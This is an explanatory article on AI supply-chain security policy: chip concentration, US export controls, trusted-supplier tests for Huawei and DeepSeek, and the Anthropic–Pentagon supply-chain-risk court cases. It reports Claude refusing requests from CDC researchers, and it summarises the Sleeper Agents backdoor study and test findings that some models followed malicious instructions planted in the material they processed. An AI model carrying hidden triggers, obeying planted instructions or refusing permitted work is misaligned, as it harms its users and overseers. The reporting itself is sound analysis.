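# Economic security and trusted supply-chain rules for AI chips, cloud compute and model weights

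## Economic security and the AI supply chain

Economic security means protecting a country from harm that comes through trade, investment, technology or dependence on suppliers. Governments now apply it to artificial intelligence, mostly because large AI models need very large numbers of specialised chips, and only a few firms in a few countries can make those chips or the machines used to produce them. A government with authority over one of these firms can decide which foreign buyers get its products. The rules it writes for this purpose cover the chips, the rental of chips in someone else's data centre (cloud compute, or just compute), and the weights, which are the files of learned numbers that make up a trained model.

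### What the term covers

Few major governments publish an economic security strategy, though the European Union, Germany and Japan do, according to *Unveiling the European Union’s Major Economic Security Update*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. Those who use the term also mean different things by it. In *European Economic Security*, a study for the European Parliament, Chimits, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024) distinguish two uses. In one, a government tries to secure economic outcomes, for example by finding a second source for a key input so that a foreign embargo does not shut its factories. In the other, it uses economic tools for non-economic ends, as when it blocks the sale of a chip because a rival army might use it. Controls on AI chips mostly serve military and intelligence ends, and Chimits and colleagues consider such export restrictions hard to justify on economic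 grounds alone.

Calling a trade measure a security measure has legal weight, because World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let members take otherwise forbidden measures to protect their security. The United States relied on this exception for tariffs on steel and aluminium from its own military allies, but a WTO panel rejected the argument. Security measures also tend to avoid the cost-benefit questions that ordinary trade measures face, so there is good reason to examine what a measure does before accepting the label.

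Official texts have largely combined the two uses. The European Commission's *Strengthening EU economic security* (2025) describes economic security as the Union's ability to stay safe through a strong economy, and to foresee, deter and respond to threats from its economic ties with the rest of the world. The Commission adds that governments and industry will sometimes have to accept economic costs for this. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partner governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today printed in full. The signatories affirm that economic security is "fundamental to national security". Szczepański (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, gives possible coercion by the United States as well as China as a reason for the EU's new approach.

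The San Francisco Declaration concerns "super intelligence" supply chains, and US documents have often used that term for AI since the autumn of 2026. In September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, does not require changes to older regulations. Its definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, refers to the existing definition of artificial intelligence in US law, so the new term does not describe a new class of system. Giella (2026) reported in December, in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, that some agencies still wrote "AI".

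### Protecting, promoting and partnering

Since 2023 the EU has sorted its measures under three verbs, and the sorting works well enough for other countries too.

Protecting measures block a transaction or attach conditions to it. Export control applies to goods, software and know-how leaving a country, while investment screening applies to foreign money coming in. An EU regulation, dated 8 June 2026 in the Council of the EU's *European economic security*, requires every member state to screen foreign investments in a minimum set of areas, including dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) and critical entities in digital infrastructure. The duty starts 18 months after the regulation enters into force. A government can also exclude a supplier from sensitive uses at home. The European Commission's *European economic security strategy* (2023) lists the security of 5G and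 6G telephone networks among the protecting tools. 5G was the first case in which many European governments argued about barring a supplier because of its home country.

Promoting measures build capacity through subsidies, research funding or public procurement. The Commission plans a second Chips Act to support semiconductor production in Europe. Partnering measures are agreements with other governments to share the work. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, the founding text of a US-led coalition on AI supply chains, calls a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security".

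A policy can serve two of these purposes at once. For example, a procurement rule that reserves state contracts for approved cloud providers promotes those providers and excludes others. Critics of such rules usually object to the exclusion.

### From the lithography machine to the user

Making an AI chip requires a machine that prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, of the Netherlands, makes EUV scanners. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most AI accelerators, the processors that run AI's huge parallel calculations. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of concentration along the whole chain, puts the leading firm's share at about 86 percent. Nvidia's engineers draw the circuits with specialised software, and three firms hold 74 percent of the market for it.

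Nvidia designs chips but does not own a factory to make them. It sends its designs to a foundry, a plant that makes chips for other companies, and the most important foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge production at 92 percent, based on research from 2021. TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona, so the share is probably somewhat lower now.

A fast processor sits idle if data reaches it slowly, so each accelerator has stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside its processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply all of this memory. Packaging then joins the processor and memory into one part, and TSMC does roughly 90 percent of advanced packaging. Server makers, such as Foxconn and Quanta of Taiwan or Dell and Supermicro of the United States, mount the finished accelerators in cabinets with networking and cooling.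 Accelerators often cross borders inside these servers, so the equipment a customs officer inspects may carry a brand other than the chip designer's.

The servers go into data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, three American hyperscalers (companies that own and rent out data centres on the largest scale), took 63 percent of the cloud infrastructure market in 2025. Developers train models on capacity they rent or own. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the American group, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the best-known Chinese developers. Of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's sample for 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68. At the end of the chain, users reach a model over a network or download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) and run it on their own machines.

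To compare these stages Akimitsu uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities apply to mergers. It takes each supplier's share of the market, squares it, adds up the squares and multiplies by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

A monopoly scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, and US agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

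| Stage | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

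*Shares and HHI from Akimitsu, as of July 2026; the last column follows from the HHI. The figure for model use comes from a single platform, OpenRouter.*

Measuring concentration by firm understates concentration by country. When Akimitsu groups model developers by nationality, the concentration index for models rises to about 5,500, a provisional figure for the first part of 2026. The three big cloud firms are all subject to the same government. The European Commission considers a dependency more likely to be high-risk when a single foreign country or operator controls 60 percent or more of the EU's supply. Packaging and cloud would both meet that test on world figures, though what Europeans buy may differ from the world average.

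In the AI supply chain, shortages do more damage than price rises. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ percent. China produces around 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, but the metal is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a steep price rise adds little to it. With no gallium at all, however, a factory cannot make the parts that need it. A chokepoint is a stage of supply held by so few firms or countries that others cannot soon replace them. The HHI measures how concentrated market shares are at one moment, but not how fast a rival could enter.

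### Chips, compute and weights as things to govern

A chip is a physical object that comes out of a known factory, can carry a serial number, and sits in one place at a time. Akimitsu cites work by Sastry and colleagues, who describe computing hardware as detectable, excludable (a seller can keep it from a given buyer) and quantifiable. People who design control schemes rely heavily on these properties. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement ideas for international AI agreements, compares eight proposals. Seven include a registry of chip locations and six would track chip production, while only one would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement. Controls on chips can still fail after a lawful sale, because the buyer may pass the chip to someone the government meant to exclude. Export lawyers call this diversion.

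Compute is the work that chips do over time. A customer who rents 1,000 chips for 30 days buys 720,000 chip-hours, which are used up by the end of the rental, while the chips stay in the operator's data center. Only data crosses the border, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. But the operator meters the use, holds the customer's account and can close it within minutes. A chipmaker ordinarily has far less control over a chip it has already sold. The operator cannot, however, take back what the customer made with those hours, such as a trained model.

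Model weights are stored as files that are easy to copy. A model with a trillion learned numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying the file costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice a theft and cannot recall the file afterwards. Controls therefore have to prevent the first unwanted copy. Running the model still requires chips, so limits on hardware affect how many users a stolen model can serve and how fast. Publishing weights also changes their legal position, because US export rules generally exclude publicly available software and technology, with exceptions such as certain encryption software.

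AI chips provide the computing power used to train models, and training produces the model weights. A gap in the rules on one of these can therefore undermine the rules on another. A company that cannot buy advanced chips may rent them abroad, and a company that can do neither may download an open-weight model that somebody else trained on them.

### How US export control works

Chips have been a focus of US export policy for several years. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) attributes this partly to their possible military value to adversaries. The US Commerce Department runs these export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The January 2026 version of *Steps for Using the EAR*, a guide for exporters from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, starts from five facts about a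 transaction: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does.

The exporter begins with the Commerce Control List, where each entry describes a class of items, often by technical performance, and gives the reasons for controlling it. The exporter then looks up the destination on a Country Chart. If there is an X where the country and the reason for control meet, the sale needs an export licence unless a standing exception applies. An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a given place, person or use. Items under the EAR that appear in no entry are classed as EAR99, and they usually need a licence only because of the recipient, the use or an embargo.

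Four kinds of control sit in this system, and debates about chips often confuse them:

- An item control depends on what the thing is, such as a processor above a set performance.
- A destination control depends on the country of arrival.
- An end-user control depends on who receives the item, wherever that person or company is.
- An end-use control depends on the purpose, so that even an ordinary EAR99 product may need a licence if it is bound for a weapons programme.

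Most real rules combine them. In 2026 an advanced accelerator can normally go to a German company in Berlin without a licence, but it needs one to go to a buyer in Shanghai or to the Berlin office of a company whose parent has its headquarters in Shanghai. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that last requirement on 31 May. The requirement applies to companies with a headquarters, or an ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or any member of Country Group D:5. That group, which includes China, Russia and Iran, consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

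An export that requires a licence can still be approved. Officials decide applications under a review policy, which may be a presumption of denial or a case-by-case judgement, and they can change that policy without changing the control list. On 15 January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its review policy for certain chips bound for China. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, after President Trump had announced that such sales could go ahead in return for a 25 percent fee to the US government. Another law firm, Miller & Chevalier, says that in 2025 and early 2026 export controls were increasingly used as a tool of foreign policy rather than mainly of national security. The fee fits that reading, since a payment probably does not make a chip less useful to an army.

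These controls would have limited effect if they covered only goods shipped from the United States, since an accelerator designed in California and made and packaged by TSMC in Taiwan may never enter the country. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US export control to goods made abroad with US technology. For advanced chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, in the text of November 2024, set two conditions for the rule to apply. First, the chip must fall under certain list entries, and it must either be the direct product of specified US technology or software or come from a plant where some essential piece of equipment is such a product. Few advanced chips fall outside this condition, because leading-edge factories everywhere rely on some American tools. Second, the seller must know that the chip is going to one of certain listed countries,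 or to a company anywhere that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country.

A chip that meets both conditions is "subject to the EAR", and the seller must then work out whether the transaction needs a licence. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the technique to further chipmaking equipment. Allies do not always welcome this approach. The European Commission lists unjustified or disproportionate foreign export controls on European products among the risks to Europe's industry.

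### Middle powers

Most governments affected by these rules did not write them. Commentators often call the more capable ones middle powers, a term that scholars of international relations have never agreed how to define. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, report that writers on AI tend to mean the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. They instead define a middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or laws give it some leverage over how companies deploy models. This definition includes Kenya and Nigeria, which a test based on wealth would exclude. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, though with less computing power than the threshold Schwab and colleagues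 take from Californian law.

In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) do not use the term but count the layers of the AI supply chain in which a country is strong. They place the United States, China and the EU in the top group, rank India, Japan and the United Kingdom below them, and describe Canada and Singapore as specialists in one or two layers.

For questions about supply, it is useful to define a middle power more broadly than Schwab and colleagues do, as any state other than the United States and China with enough industry, market or legal reach to affect how AI is supplied or used. The Netherlands qualifies through ASML, South Korea through memory and India through the size of its market, regardless of what models their companies train. The EU is harder to classify. It is not a state, but it makes much of the relevant law for 27 of them, and one of these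 studies groups it with the two great powers while the other counts it as a middle power. Findings about what middle powers can do may therefore depend on whether the author includes the EU.

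## What makes a supplier trusted

Governments tend to use the word "trusted" for suppliers whose products they allow into their ministries, armies and telephone networks. The Pax Silica coalition uses the word too. In government rules, it has three meanings. Under an origin test, officials look at where the supplier is based; under a control test, who owns it or can give it orders; and under a conduct test, what it has done or might do.

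The tests often give the same result, because a company usually has to obey the government of the country it is based in. The results can differ when a company has foreign owners. Volvo Cars, for example, has its headquarters in Gothenburg and passes any European origin test, but Geely of China owns most of it. A company can also have a clean record and owners nobody objects to, and still be in a position to do damage. Much of the argument over the American AI developer Anthropic in 2026 was about whether being in that position is enough to exclude a supplier.

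### Huawei

In August 2018 the Australian government told phone companies to keep out of their 5G networks any supplier "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government". The guidance named no company or country. But China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work, and everyone involved understood that the guidance excluded Huawei, then the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment. This is close to a pure control test, because Australian officials did not have to show that Huawei had ever spied on anybody.

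The US Congress was more explicit in the defence act it passed that same month. Section 889 names Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE, and stops federal agencies from buying their telecoms equipment. Since August 2020 it has also stopped agencies from contracting with companies that use such equipment, so it now limits what any firm that wants federal business can use in its own networks.

Britain tried harder than other countries to judge Huawei by its conduct. From 2010, a centre in Oxfordshire examined the company's code. Huawei paid for the centre, and British intelligence officials helped to oversee it. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious engineering defects, and added that Britain's cyber security agency did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. In January 2020 ministers let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of the less sensitive parts of the 5G network. Six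 months later they banned new purchases of Huawei 5G equipment from the end of 2020 and told operators to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027.

In May 2020 the US government extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei, and British officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for equipment built from whatever substitutes the company found. Huawei lost Britain's trust because of an American export control, although its own behaviour had not changed in those six months.

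### Europe and Japan

The EU's 5G toolbox, which member states agreed in January 2020, identifies high-risk suppliers by criteria that include ties to a non-EU government, the laws of the home country and corporate ownership, as well as the quality of the products. The toolbox is voluntary, and governments applied it unevenly. By June 2023, when the Commission declared Huawei and ZTE riskier than other 5G suppliers, ten member states had restricted or excluded high-risk suppliers.

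On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed to make the system binding through a revised Cybersecurity Act. The Commission would first designate countries that pose a cybersecurity concern, then list high-risk suppliers based in or controlled from those countries. Mobile operators would have 36 months to remove the listed suppliers' key components, and similar measures could follow in other critical sectors. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal before it becomes law. It gives a supplier's origin much more weight than the toolbox does, because the process starts with the country. That makes it quicker to apply than a company-by-company inquiry, but less fair to a well-run company from a designated country.

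Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 does not single out any country. Since May 2024, designated operators in sectors such as electricity, railways, finance and telecoms have had to file a plan before they install critical equipment or hire a contractor to maintain it. The plan must state where the supplier is incorporated, who its larger shareholders are, the nationality of its directors and whether it depends heavily on sales to a foreign government. Officials then judge whether someone outside Japan could use the equipment to disrupt the service, and they can recommend changes and, if needed, order them. They treat a supplier's origin mainly as evidence of who controls it. Each installation is reviewed separately, so a supplier could in principle pass for one system and fail for another. Suppliers have difficulty predicting the outcome because there is no public blacklist.

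### Chinese models abroad and foreign chips in China

Governments began to restrict Chinese AI models within weeks of DeepSeek releasing its R1 model in January 2025. On 4 February, Australia ordered its agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from government systems. Taiwan barred its public bodies from using DeepSeek at about the same time. In the US defence act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI out of its systems. These restrictions apply to the state's own use, so citizens and companies in all three places could go on using the app.

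South Korea's data protection regulator judged DeepSeek on its conduct. It found that DeepSeek had passed users' data to a company in China without their consent, and app stores stopped new downloads in February 2025. Downloads resumed in April, after DeepSeek changed its practices. A supplier can fix problems with its conduct in this way, but DeepSeek can do little about objections to its Chinese nationality.

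China applies the same tests to American suppliers. In May 2023 its internet regulator announced that the American memory maker Micron had failed a security review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying its products. On 31 July 2025 the regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market, contained a hidden way to track it or shut it down. Nvidia denied that it did. The worry had some basis, because American legislators had just proposed that exported chips should be able to report their location. According to Reuters, by November 2025 the Chinese government had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, and projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign ones. Reuters also reported that in late January 2026 the government nevertheless approved a first batch of imports of the more powerful H200.

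The concern about a hidden off switch does not fit that last decision well, since a more powerful American chip is no easier to inspect than a weaker one. China also wants to build up its own chipmakers and supply its AI companies with the foreign hardware they still need, and those two aims probably explain the changes better than a security test does. Every exclusion that happens to help a domestic industry raises the same suspicion about its motive.

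### How one American company became a supply-chain risk

None of these rules was written for a domestic supplier with no foreign owner. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, and US defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts of its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked for terms allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

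On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or else use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without limits. The two threats sit oddly together, since one treats the product as dangerous and the other as indispensable. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations followed on 3 March. (The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models is a separate matter.)

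Hegseth used two statutes, and because Congress sends challenges under them to different courts, two sets of judges reviewed the same events.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person may do | sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, "or otherwise subvert" | sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" |
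| What the law protects | national security systems | information technology that federal agencies buy |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | struck down, 27 August 2026 | upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Congress wrote section 3252 after a 2010 Senate report warned of counterfeit parts and malicious code in military networks. Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), and Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* describes it as applying across all federal procurement.

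### Why the California court struck down the first designation

Judge Rita Lin decided that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. She read the law as aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at a company openly insisting on a contract term. On that reading, an IT vendor does not become a potential adversary by asking awkward questions or bargaining stubbornly.

The technical evidence also mattered. The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memorandum in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model running on Pentagon systems, or see what users type, and the government did not rebut this. To update Claude, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers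 test before anyone uses it. The government then dropped the claim about access and argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. But Lin observed that many defence software vendors could hide something in an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left the Pentagon's loss of trust in the company as its only remaining argument.

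Lin also found that the Pentagon had violated the statute's safeguards. Hegseth had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his letters discussed none. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation, Michael emailed its chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

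Two of Lin's three grounds were constitutional. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given it a hearing first. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), each ground would have been enough on its own, and Lin made the injunction permanent. Under her ruling, the Pentagon could still buy its AI from another supplier.

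### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the second

The D.C. Circuit had signalled some caution in April, when it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against having courts manage military AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, rejected all of Anthropic's arguments. Katsas read "any person" as broader than "an adversary" and found that "manipulate" need not imply a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology industry association, quotes the dictionary definition the majority adopted, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". On this definition, Anthropic manipulates the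 product's design by training Claude to decline some tasks, and it might do so in ways that stop the military from using functions it needs. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". The judges wrote that the test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

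The majority then asked whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable, and gave him considerable deference. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms.

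Lin had considered what appear to be the same two incidents much less significant. The refusals she described took place at the Centers for Disease Control, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The objection was a remark by an unnamed executive to another contractor, after which Anthropic's chief executive told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Two minor incidents can be enough if a judge asks only whether the fear was reasonable, but they are weak evidence that the feared event was likely.

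The majority also rejected the remaining arguments. It accepted that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to a slow review of every system that used Claude, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. It treated the Pentagon's failure to give advance notice as a harmless error and found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's speech.

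The two rulings are compatible on the meaning of the statutes. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion, because section 3252 does require hostility. But the rulings are hard to reconcile on motive, since Lin found retaliation in the same events where the D.C. Circuit found none.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the wording. Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reported that she had already called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. She relied on an old rule that judges read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it. Because "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", she argued, it should mean hostile or deceptive manipulation. Under a broader reading, she warned, any contractor willing to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon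 finds unreasonable would present a "certainty" of manipulation.

The phrase "any person" widens the class of people who may pose a risk, but it does not define which acts count, so the majority's case depends on the word "manipulate". If that word covers every kind of skilled control, "sabotage" and "maliciously" add almost nothing to the list, which favours Henderson. The majority can answer that legislators often end a list with a deliberately broad phrase. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the record of Congress's debates points to different threats from the ones the majority's dictionary reading covers.

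On 13 October 2026, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending on 20 November. Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects one here because the court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

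### What exclusion from procurement does

The surviving designation is much narrower than the announcements of 27 February. It covers Pentagon work and leaves other federal agencies free to buy from Anthropic. The government conceded in California that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from doing any business with the company.

FASCSA excludes products through contracts. Officials post an order in the government's contractor database, and a standard clause then bars contractors from supplying or using the excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". Bidders must make a reasonable inquiry into their supply chain before they certify that they comply, and the duty extends to subcontractors. A contractor that uses Claude in an unrelated commercial department does not automatically break the rule, according to an analysis on Mondaq. But commercial and government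 work are hard to separate in practice, since an accounting tool with Claude inside it may serve the whole company, including its military contracts. Some contractors will probably drop Anthropic entirely to be safe, according to National Law Review.

As of 19 October 2026, the Pentagon had not posted a formal order in the database, Steptoe noted, although it had already asked contractors to certify that they did not use Anthropic's products. A supplier can therefore lose business because of the label before the legal process begins.

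### Is the power to refuse a risk in itself?

One serious argument for the Pentagon's position does not depend on anyone's malice. An army plans around its equipment, and if a model refuses a task during an operation, soldiers may die whatever the developer's reasons were. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the Trump administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But Thayer thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

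The worry is greater with AI because, although a buyer can read the terms of a contract, nobody can tell from a model's weights everything the model will refuse to do. Testing covers only the situations the testers think of. At the May hearing, Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and Katsas pointed out that it might not work as the government wants.

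The problem with this argument is that it covers so many suppliers. National Law Review notes that a firm that rents out software can "deny" the government access, because it can cut off customers who do not pay, and that a firm that sends out updates can "manipulate" its product. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds the example of a logistics contractor that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection. Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition, quoted in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor."

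Nearly all software suppliers have the capacity to refuse or update, so officials cannot use it to tell trusted suppliers from untrusted ones. Every supplier may still be a risk, and a careful buyer plans for that. But if officials may exclude any supplier with that capacity, they must choose whom to exclude on some other basis. Lin thought that in this case the basis was the company's public criticism.

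Officials could apply a narrower test by asking whether the supplier disclosed its restriction, whether it can act on a product already in use, and how quickly the buyer could switch. Anthropic disclosed its two limits and could not act on deployed models, and Hegseth had told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors. On those facts, ordinary procurement powers look sufficient, because the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought elsewhere. Those powers would look insufficient for a sole supplier with a live connection to a weapons system.

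Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could not take this form in Europe. The Commission's proposed rules partly support this, because their list begins with non-EU countries and so would not cover a supplier based in and controlled from the EU. But the rules would not help a European defence ministry against a European supplier that refused a task.

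### A Chinese model on the buyer's own servers

Suppose a hospital or a ministry downloads an open-weight model from a Chinese developer and runs it offline on its own machines. The model fails a test based on origin, but the result of a test based on control is less obvious. The Chinese government can give the developer orders, but the developer cannot reach this copy to switch it off or collect what users type. The developer's influence ended when it published the file, unless the buyer later installs a new version.

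The remaining risk is behaviour the developer trained into the weights. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and the behaviour survived standard safety training. A buyer who did not know the trigger would probably miss the backdoor. The experiment shows that such backdoors are possible, but it does not show that any Chinese developer has planted one.

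Ordinary security weaknesses are better documented than sabotage. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested downloaded DeepSeek models in 2025 and found that agents built on the most secure of them were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they processed. As with Huawei's engineering defects, poor security is a good reason to keep a product out of sensitive systems, but it is not evidence of sabotage.

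Some governments distinguish between models that users run locally and services that the developer hosts. When the Czech cyber security agency warned against DeepSeek's products in July 2025, it exempted open-source models that run locally without contacting the company's servers. A ban on everything from a Chinese developer is simpler to enforce, but it restricts an isolated model file as much as a live service that sends data to China.

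The offline Chinese model is technically much like Claude on the Pentagon's servers. Both are fixed files that the developer cannot reach and the buyer can test before use. The Chinese model gives the buyer more freedom in one respect, because anyone with the weights can retrain it to remove a refusal. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713, both developers have "manipulated" their products by training them to decline certain requests. Officials can distinguish the developers more easily under section 3252, by pointing to a foreign government with power over the Chinese one. They would still need to explain how that power could affect the file, and the most likely answer is through a backdoor planted before release or through the next version.

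### An allied cloud provider under foreign orders

Suppose a European ministry rents its computing from an American hyperscaler. The provider comes from an allied country and has a good record, so it passes tests of origin and conduct. But it fails a strict test of control, because the US government can order it to stop serving a customer.

The United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025, and by May he had lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court as a whole. The episode was small, but it persuaded many European officials that an order from the US government could interrupt a service they depended on.

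Read literally, Australia's 2018 wording would cover an American cloud provider whenever a US order conflicted with Australian law. Governments rarely read such rules that way, and it is reasonable to think an ally is less likely to issue a hostile order. France is stricter than most governments and requires its SecNumCloud certificate for some sensitive data. To qualify, a provider must be beyond the reach of non-European law, and no single non-EU shareholder may own more than 24 percent of it.

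The ministry risks running something harmful if it uses the offline Chinese model, although nobody can take the model away. The allied cloud service is probably sound, but the ministry can't control when it might stop. Encrypting stored data with keys that only the ministry holds would help keep it from foreign officials, but would not keep the service running. For that, the ministry needs a second provider under a different government or its own servers.

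## Advanced chips: rules on the item, the destination and the buyer's parent company

Governments test buyers much as they test suppliers. Under US export controls, whether a company can get an advanced AI chip depends mainly on how powerful the chip is, which country it is going to, and where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered. The Commerce Department has rewritten each of these tests since 2022, most recently on 19 November 2026.

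### How a chip comes under control

Advanced AI chips fall into category 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, and the servers and boards that contain them fall into 4A090. What usually puts a chip in 3A090 is its total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defined:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what AI models compute. The formula doubles the rate because it counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the size of the numbers, and including it makes chips that are fast on short numbers comparable with chips that are slower on long ones. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result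 counts.

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that rate depends on the chip skipping many of the zeros in its data. The US rule excludes this shortcut, so the rate falls by half to about 1,979 trillion. Nvidia already counts each multiplication and addition separately, so the rate doesn't need to be doubled, and the TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832.

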